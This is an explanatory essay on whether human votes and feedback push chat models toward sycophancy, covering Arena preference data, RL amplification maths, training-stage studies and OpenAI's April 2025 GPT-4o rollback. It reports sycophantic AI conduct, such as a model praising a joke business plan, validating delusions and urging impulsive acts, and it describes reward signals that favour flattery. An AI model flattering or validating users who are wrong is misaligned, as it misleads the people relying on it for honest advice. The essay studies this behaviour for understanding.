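Simply replacing arena voters with experts would have drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues describe expert judgements as slow and expensive to collect. MedArena needed about eight months to gather its votes, a tiny fraction of Arena's total, and they were too few to reliably separate its two leading models. By November 2025 the makers of both models had newer ones available, so the ranking was of limited use to a doctor choosing an assistant that month.

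Evidence from SciArena suggests that language models aren't yet a good substitute for the missing experts. Zhao and colleagues asked various models to pick the better answer in 2,000 of the site's battles. The best judge, o3, agreed with the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Lay voters also bring their own questions, which an exam writer might never think of. Ehud Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, is generally critical of leaderboards but considers Arena one of the best because it uses real questions and measures things people care about. His main complaint, that large developers game it, is about how companies use the votes, and it would also apply to expert votes if developers had the same incentive to win them.

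Finally, users know what they were trying to do. A professional speechwriter can tell whether a wedding speech is well constructed, but the man who asked for it is the better judge of whether it sounds like him. Some requests need both kinds of judge. When MedArena's clinicians gave reasons for their votes on explanations meant for patients, 60% of the reasons concerned clear presentation. Clinicians are well placed to notice a medical error in such an explanation, but they were guessing whether a patient would find it clear.

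## Do votes reward sycophancy?

In Chatbot Arena's data, the answer that agreed more with the user won somewhat more often than it lost, even on some claims that should have been corrected. Training can turn a slight preference like this into a strong tendency to agree. Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in today's models comes from this effect.

The idea that human feedback rewards sycophancy goes back largely to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in existing human preference data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) adds that this held after Sharma's team controlled for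 truthfulness and other qualities.

Users are often right, and an assistant should agree with them when they are. To find out whether voters reward sycophancy, researchers also have to judge whether the user was correct.

### Telling sycophancy from warranted agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a two-step automated grader for this purpose. It is a language model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the main results) given written rules and examples.

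The grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation (6). If the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, the grader flags the answer as inappropriate agreement.

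Suppose a man writes that he read his girlfriend's messages because she had been distant, and that this was fair. The reply "You had every right to know" would be explicit validation of an invalid claim, and the grader should flag it. The reply "It's natural to worry, but you invaded her privacy" would probably count as a soft challenge. If he had instead claimed, correctly, that she was entitled to be angry, the grader would not flag a reply that agreed with him.

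Three of the researchers labelled 299 examples by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. It did about as well on another 99 examples labelled by five experts. That is good for a task this subjective, but the test on those 99 examples covered only the yes-or-no flag, while the main results depend on the seven-step scale.

### What Chatbot Arena's voters preferred

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and graded those in which the user made a claim. This left 12,759 examples from Chatbot Arena and 18,060 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer. It also left 32,891 pairs from Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries compared four answers at a time.

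| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In about half of the Arena cases, both answers agreed with the user to the same degree, so something else must have decided the vote. Where they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. (The researchers don't report this figure. It is 28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8), using numbers from the table.) With this many cases, the Arena gap has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain it.

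These figures allow a rough estimate of how many rating points a model could gain from agreeableness. At least a quarter of the sampled Arena conversations contained a claim. If a model won 59% of decisive votes in a quarter of its battles and 50% in the rest, it would gain about 16 points. This is close to the 18 points associated with one standard deviation more bold text in the fully adjusted French data. The estimate assumes that the agreeableness itself won the votes, which the table doesn't prove.

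The average also hides large differences between kinds of claim. The next table gives the gap for several of them, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
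| Contested, about the nature of AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The +14.2 for valid factual claims is no cause for concern, because voters should prefer an answer that confirms something true. The +23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is concerning, and it is the largest gap in the table. Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when the user was wrong about how to treat other people, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in those cases.

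Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret their results more mildly. They describe the preference for validation as weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, and conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. This is a fair summary of the three datasets together, but not of Arena's data alone. The gap in Arena's data also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when the user's claim had minor consequences to 16.3 when it had serious ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

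All the researchers did this work at Meta, which trains chat models and submitted the customised Llama 4 to Arena. Meta might welcome a finding that preference data isn't the main cause of sycophancy. I doubt that this explains their interpretation, though, because the same paper also reports a problem for any company that personalises its assistant. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

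Sample size and differences between models are better reasons to be careful with the +23.4. The researchers report only that each group contains more than 100 cases. With just 100, the true gap would almost certainly still be above zero, but it might be no larger than the gap for valid facts. The two answers in an Arena battle also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won because it was longer or came from a stronger model.

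The scale also counts a soft challenge as more agreeable than a strong one, so a voter who prefers a gentle correction to a blunt one adds to the gap, even though both answers correct her. The yes-or-no flag doesn't have this problem, and by that measure, winning answers in Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely than losing ones to contain inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for tact.

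### Flattery and tact

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested how far common measures of sycophancy confuse it with receptiveness. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose top-ranked comment answered yes. A language model rewrote those comments to acknowledge the poster's perspective while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on a combined measure of "social sycophancy", which counts validation, positivity, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

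The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of replies that both told the asker he was in the wrong. People rated the tactful version of a human comment 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. For model-written replies, the gain was only 0.13 points, perhaps because the models had already been civil. The overall pattern was the same among participants who thought the asker was in the wrong.

So an assistant can win approval by disagreeing politely, which is encouraging for anyone trying to optimise for votes without making a model sycophantic. But the participants were judging advice to a stranger, whereas Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. People more readily approve of a tactful correction when it is aimed at someone else.

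Blatant flattery seems to appeal to people less. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. A language model wrote two versions of an answer to each question, one of which agreed excessively with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as they would have if flattery made no difference.

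This design is better than a comparison of existing answers because the two versions were meant to differ only in flattery. But with 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the result doesn't rule out a preference as strong as Arena's 59%. The flattery was also crude. In the printed example, an answer about the benefits of exercise praises the "insightful question" and marvels at how perfectly exercise aligns with good health, which few people would mistake for sincere agreement.

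In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by an AI reply that ranged from critical to glorifying. As the replies became more validating, trust in the assistant and its perceived competence first rose and then fell. If votes follow trust, an arena would reward some validation but penalise a model that overdoes it.

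In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, more often than people did. Reward models trained on human choices picked it about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. The three automated judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Shapira and colleagues suggest replacing human raters with written rules or supervision by models to avoid inheriting the raters' bias, but on this evidence the replacement could easily have a stronger bias.

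### How optimisation amplifies a slight preference

Reinforcement learning can turn a 59% preference for agreement into a stronger tendency to agree. A model that matched the proportions in the votes would still disagree with users often, but reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever gets the most reward, limited by the penalty for differing from the starting model.

Shapira and colleagues analyse what this does to sycophancy. Let p0(y) be the chance that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and b the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new model gives answer y with a probability

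p(y) ∝ p0(y) × e^(r(y)/b)

The formula uses ∝, "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/b. A small b means a weak penalty, which lets training move the model further.

This idealised example uses the Arena figures, but none of the researchers report the calculation. Suppose the starting model gives agreeable answers 20% of the time, and agreeableness is the only difference between answers that affects the reward.

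1. Among pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won 59%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its reward is higher by ln(28.4/19.8), or 0.36.
2. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.36/0.1), or about 37.
3. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplied by 37, they become about 9.2.
4. Odds of 9.2 correspond to a share of 9.2/10.2, or about 90%.

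The model's rate of agreement therefore rises from 20% to 90%, although voters preferred agreement only 59% of the time. The next table shows the same calculation with other penalties, and with the much weaker preference in Community Alignment.

| Penalty b | Agreeable answers, Arena preference | Agreeable answers, Community Alignment preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 23% |
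| 0.2 | 60% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 40% |

Even the preference in Community Alignment, which is barely noticeable, doubles the share of agreeable answers when the penalty is weak enough.

The example depends on several assumptions that don't hold in practice. It treats the 59% as the effect of agreeableness alone, when length, formatting and model strength may explain part of it. It also assumes that the reward model learns the voters' preference perfectly and that training reaches the optimum. The 59% comes from all kinds of claims, so many of the extra agreeable answers would go to users who are right.

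Developers also use rewards other than votes. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. If one of these signals strongly rewards accuracy, flattering a user who is wrong about a fact may lower the total reward. By the same formula, if correct answers in the example beat agreeable but false ones 59% of the time, the share of agreeable answers would fall from 20% to less than 1%.

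Which way a model moves therefore depends on which kind of answer earns more reward. For a prompt in which the user says something false, Shapira and colleagues give the change in the share of agreeable answers as

change = p(1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

Here p is the starting share, m1 and m0 are the averages of e^(r/b) over agreeable and corrective answers, and Z is the average over all answers. In the example, this comes to 0.16 × 35.9 / 8.2, or about 70 percentage points. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has almost no agreement to amplify. When the penalty is weak, e^(r/b) grows so fast with r that a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can outweigh a general preference for correction.

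The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt, half endorsing the mistake and half correcting it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

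They then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. This is decent evidence for the mechanism. It also means these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which is more encouraging than the idealised example.

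Developers could block the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.36 would cancel the advantage exactly and keep the share at 20%. However, it is hard to recognise such answers reliably during training. If tactful answers were misclassified as agreement, for instance, the penalty would train the model to be rude.

The researchers also conjecture that feedback is most biased when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Arena collects votes this way. The +23.4 for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but HH-RLHF had the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to be a test.

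Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment produced a much smaller effect than the idealised example. They screened 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They then used judges with these values to train a small Llama model by reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only about 3 percentage points higher when the judge stressed a value than when it suppressed it. Among randomly chosen values, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Longer training or a weaker penalty might have had a larger effect, but the result suggests that rewarding sycophancy does not always make a model much more sycophantic quickly.

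### Sycophancy before preference training

If votes and other preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They gave each copy three tests:

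- SycEval asks a mathematical or medical question and then disputes the answer with increasing insistence. The score is how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The Perez test describes a user's background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often it picks the user's.
- ELEPHANT asks for advice, often about a personal conflict. The score combines how often the answer validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

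| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
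| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Over all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average (calculated from the table). Supervised fine-tuning had far larger effects. It raised every Perez and ELEPHANT score, by between 8 and 35 points, and lowered every SycEval score.

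Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training begins. They also searched the training data for material that activates an internal pattern linked to sycophancy in each model. The four datasets that activated it most were used for supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove they caused the sycophancy.

This is strong evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy. Some of the rise on ELEPHANT may reflect tact, since Isley and colleagues found that three of its measures also respond to it. But tact can't explain the rise on the Perez test, which records only which side the model takes. Something in the example answers, or in learning to act as an assistant at all, makes models adopt the user's opinions.

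These results are weaker evidence about live votes. The developers trained on fixed preference pairs prepared in advance, using direct preference optimisation or a variant. A company with a popular product can repeatedly collect feedback from its users, retrain the model and release it. Small shifts in each round could add up to a large one, which a test of one round on curated data wouldn't detect. OpenAI's GPT-4o became markedly more flattering after an April 2025 update that used feedback from ChatGPT's users.

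Fixed pairs also let the developer filter out flattering winners before training. The training method also matters. Shapira and colleagues tested a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, the kind of training their formula describes, and found it more sycophantic than before.

Preferences may also shape a model before the preference-training stage. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says that the answers it uses for supervised fine-tuning come from humans or from existing models. If an existing model learned to flatter from votes, a new model fine-tuned on its answers can learn to flatter too, before it is trained on any votes. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the sycophancy would then appear to come from supervised fine-tuning, although votes had caused it in the earlier model. It is unclear how often this happens.

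The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some scores had little room to rise. SmolLM3, for example, already took the user's side 91.8% of the time on the Perez test before preference training. OLMo 3's largest late increase on that test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards correct answers that a program can check. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not necessarily prevent sycophancy on questions of opinion.

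### Do higher-ranked models flatter more?

If voters reward agreement, one might expect the models at the top of Arena's list to be the most sycophantic. It is hard to check, partly because a model doesn't have a single level of sycophancy to compare with its rank. syco-bench, a public comparison of chat models, has four tests:

- whether a model sides with the user against a friend
- whether it adopts the user's position
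- whether it favours an idea more when the user claims it
- whether it plays along with delusions

Models differ substantially on each of the four tests, but their results are only weakly related across tests. A higher Arena rank could therefore be associated with more sycophancy on one test and less on another.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* in which 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Sycophancy was clearly common among those models, but an average across them doesn't show whether the ones voters liked best were more sycophantic than the others.

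Yu and Rau's 2026 comparison of ten models is closer to what is needed. Each model gave five replies to each of 20 real accounts of conflict, and language models rated how sycophantic the replies seemed. Several of the ten, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also appear in the June 2026 Arena ratings quoted earlier. But ten models are so few that a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Yu and Rau also found that model raters follow the same five levels as people but calibrate their scores differently.

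The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now has a test, AA-PersonalityBench, of how models communicate, regardless of whether they are correct. According to the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, the test scores 30 personality traits, combines them into eight indexes and measures 21 further characteristics. Comparing scores like these with Arena ratings from the same day could show whether high-ranked models communicate in similar ways. The scores would reveal sycophancy only if the test distinguishes general warmth from warmth towards people who are wrong. Outsiders can't easily check this because the dataset is private.

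Developers choose the comparisons in the figures they publish. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report switches its baseline between two older Gemini models so that Argon always comes out ahead, and names sycophancy as the clearest case.

There is therefore no good estimate of how sycophancy varies with Arena rank, and even a good one would be easy to misread. More capable models may be better at noticing a user's mistakes, so top-ranked models could be less sycophantic than low-ranked ones even if pursuing votes made every developer's model more sycophantic. Models in ordinary battles also aren't given a profile of the user, so neither the votes nor a test on similar prompts would capture the extra agreement that personalisation produces.

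Comparing variants of the same model would be more informative. A developer that tests ten private variants on Arena could run each through a grader like Bhattacharjee and colleagues' and see whether the variant voters prefer is more likely than the other nine to agree inappropriately.

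## What did the April 2025 GPT-4o rollback show about user feedback?

In April 2025 OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on some of its users and released the one they liked best. The update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case shows that users' immediate approval can mislead a developer about which model to release. It doesn't show which part of the update caused the flattery, and the approval came from ChatGPT users rather than arena voters.

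### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the second, OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

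Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". By 26 April he had admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning it praises too much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

VentureBeat (2025) describes a widely shared Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a joke business plan to sell "shit on a stick" was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

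Screenshots like these show the model's worst answers. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that users began baiting the model into ridiculous answers. OpenAI doesn't say in either of its accounts how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI prepares an update by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

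OpenAI already had a "primary" reward signal that discouraged sycophancy, though it doesn't explain what this signal measured. In its view, the changes together weakened the primary signal's influence, and the users' ratings probably pushed the model further towards agreement. OpenAI is more certain of some parts of this explanation than of others:

| Part of the explanation | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
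|---|---|
| The update added thumbs data as a reward signal | As a fact |
| Changes that each looked beneficial together made the model sycophantic | As an "early assessment" that they "may have played a part" |
| Together, the changes weakened the primary signal | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, without evidence of a broad effect |

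The reinforcement-learning formula used earlier shows how changes that look harmless individually could do this together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model flatters users in 20% of its answers, the penalty b for differing from the starting model is 0.1, and the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.30 lower than frank ones. Suppose also that each of three changes raises the relative reward for flattery by 0.15.

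| Changes included | Reward for flattery, relative to frankness | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 1% |
| One | −0.15 | 5% |
| Two | 0 | 20% |
| Three | +0.15 | 53% |

Testing each change separately would show a rise from 1% to 5%, which is easy to miss without a test for sycophancy. Adding up three such rises would predict about 13%, not 53%. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. The real changes also weren't all rewards. Memory, for example, gives the model information about the user.

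Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, blame user feedback more directly. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for this investigation. The reporters write that OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into the update and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

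But the thumbs ratings probably weren't the whole cause, because the late-March version that OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. Both newspapers report this, and Altman himself complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain flattery in March. The earlier flattery may have come from another kind of feedback. To Vima reports that OpenAI's researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices, but the article doesn't link this practice to a particular update.

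It isn't certain that using thumbs ratings in training was new. OpenAI's April statement describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but its May account presents the reward signal based on them as an addition. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may previously have used them for something else, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning.

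To find the cause, OpenAI could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure the sycophancy of each version. OpenAI did not report such a comparison in either of its accounts.

### Varying the weight of user approval

Meta has published a roughly similar experiment that used a different signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. They first trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, then gave its score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

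In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one. The helpfulness score fell as the weight increased, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. When the researchers read the answers, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. They also found that optimising too strongly for hearts could make a model add repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

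These results fit OpenAI's explanation that a new reward can weaken the others. With the high weight on hearts, helpfulness made up 54% of the total weight instead of 70%, and Han and colleagues suggest that effort spent on one objective leaves less for the rest. But they didn't measure sycophancy, and the helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models rather than human judges. They also consider the moderate version a healthy balance, so the experiment isn't a reason to avoid user feedback altogether.

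Another team at Meta gave thumbs ratings a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They based their main reward on the preferences of trained annotators because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predicted thumbs-up reactions to select answers for fine-tuning, but consider using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

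### The release decision

OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy.

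The A/B tests also looked good. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers created many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The standout was a version that employees came to call HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

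The objections came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge its manner. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The reporters describe a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They write that the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but if the reporters are right, OpenAI knew more than its own account suggests.

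OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called the launch the wrong decision. A direct test for sycophancy might well have changed that decision. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The good A/B results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings when testing it, so good ratings were likely whether or not the answers had become more useful. Preferences and daily returns differed from the new reward, but they also depend largely on what users like, so the three favourable results were not three independent reasons to release the model.

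Users in the A/B test liked HH, so it is puzzling that so many people complained about it soon afterwards. In its April statement, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which ignored how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that pleases someone once could easily annoy them the twentieth time. But according to the New York Times investigation, the complaints began right away, before most people could have tired of the flattery.

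Alternatively, most users may have kept liking HH. The investigation describes the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said some people appreciated HH's outgoing, emoji-filled personality. If most users did like HH, a longer A/B test might have favoured it too, and OpenAI would have needed a measure other than approval to see what was wrong.

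### Thumbs data compared with arena votes

Thumbs ratings and arena votes both record what a user thought of an answer at the time, but people give them in different circumstances.

| | Thumbs data | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | One answer | Two answers to the same prompt |
| Setting | An ordinary conversation with a known assistant | A test with the models' names hidden |
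| Who judges | Any user of the product who presses the button | People who chose to visit an arena |
| Earlier use of the model | Possibly days or months | Usually none that the voter knows of |

Users who rate one answer at a time have less chance to notice flattery. Someone who reads only that her plan is brilliant has nothing to compare it with, while an arena voter may see one model praise the plan and the other point out that it loses money. But arena voters are asked for a verdict on every pair, so their votes can reveal preferences too weak to make anyone press a thumbs button. In Arena's data, for example, the more agreeable answer had a 59% win rate.

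Thumbs ratings also depend on what the user is doing. A user planning a wedding may be more likely to press thumbs-up than one fixing a printer, regardless of the answers. If wedding answers also tend to be cheerful, a reward model may learn to score cheerful answers higher, even though the approval came from the user's mood. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

Flattery is probably more rewarding in ChatGPT than in an arena. OpenAI writes that the episode taught it how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. An assistant with a memory can also tailor its praise using stored details about the user, which an anonymous model in an arena battle usually can't do. In both settings, though, people judge answers to their own prompts.

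ChatGPT's users resemble the general public far more than an arena's visitors do. OpenAI put their number at 500 million a week in April 2025. But few people rate answers, and those who do may not be typical. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages.

Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may also have learned to distrust its compliments, which a newcomer in an arena hasn't had time to do. That experience helps only if it changes how she rates the next answer.

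The side-by-side choices that OpenAI collected inside ChatGPT are closer to arena votes. In both, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, but the ChatGPT choices come from the product's regular users during ordinary conversations. If To Vima's report is right, OpenAI trained GPT-4o's updates on data very similar to arena votes, although its explanation of the April failure mentions only thumbs data.

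### How far the case applies to arenas

The way OpenAI chose HH is more relevant to arenas than the thumbs reward is. OpenAI had a handful of versions that had all done well on other tests, and it chose between them based on users' reactions. A provider that picks among private variants by arena score could make the same mistake, because tone can easily decide the result when the candidates are similar in ability.

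This case doesn't show whether Arena's voters would have chosen HH, because OpenAI's accounts don't report an arena score for it. Voters would have seen its answer beside a competitor's, usually for one exchange and without any memory of earlier conversations. They might have found its praise ridiculous, or liked it even more because they hadn't had time to tire of it.

HH's sycophancy was also unusually easy to catch. VentureBeat reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, said GPT-4o had been "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that praised weak plans slightly too often, in measured language, would draw few complaints on Reddit. It could win A/B tests and arena votes for months before anyone outside the company noticed a problem.

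### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its deployment process
- give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback
- block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
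- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- let users choose between several personalities.

OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong, which was to release the update. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since companies rarely announce the versions they decide not to release.

OpenAI began scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

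The improvement was measured against the GPT-4o then in use, not HH, so it doesn't simply reflect the removal of a version already known to be bad. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader behind these results also supplied the training reward. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever the grader scored as flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction in blatant sycophancy but argues that targeting one visible behaviour won't work in the long term, because what remains will be harder to notice.

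OpenAI's later reports put more emphasis on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the assistant. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for it. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) both include such tests but have no section on sycophancy. The two problems overlap, but a model can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging unhealthy dependence. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, since it promised to run the tests but did not promise to publish the results.

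OpenAI does keep its promise to communicate about smaller updates in the August report, which also shows how it now handles conflicting results. The new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated test about self-harm, with 90.1% of its messages meeting OpenAI's rules, compared with 96.7% for the older model. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave online results more weight than a warning from another test, but this time it used the online trials to look for bad answers and not just to ask whether users liked the model.

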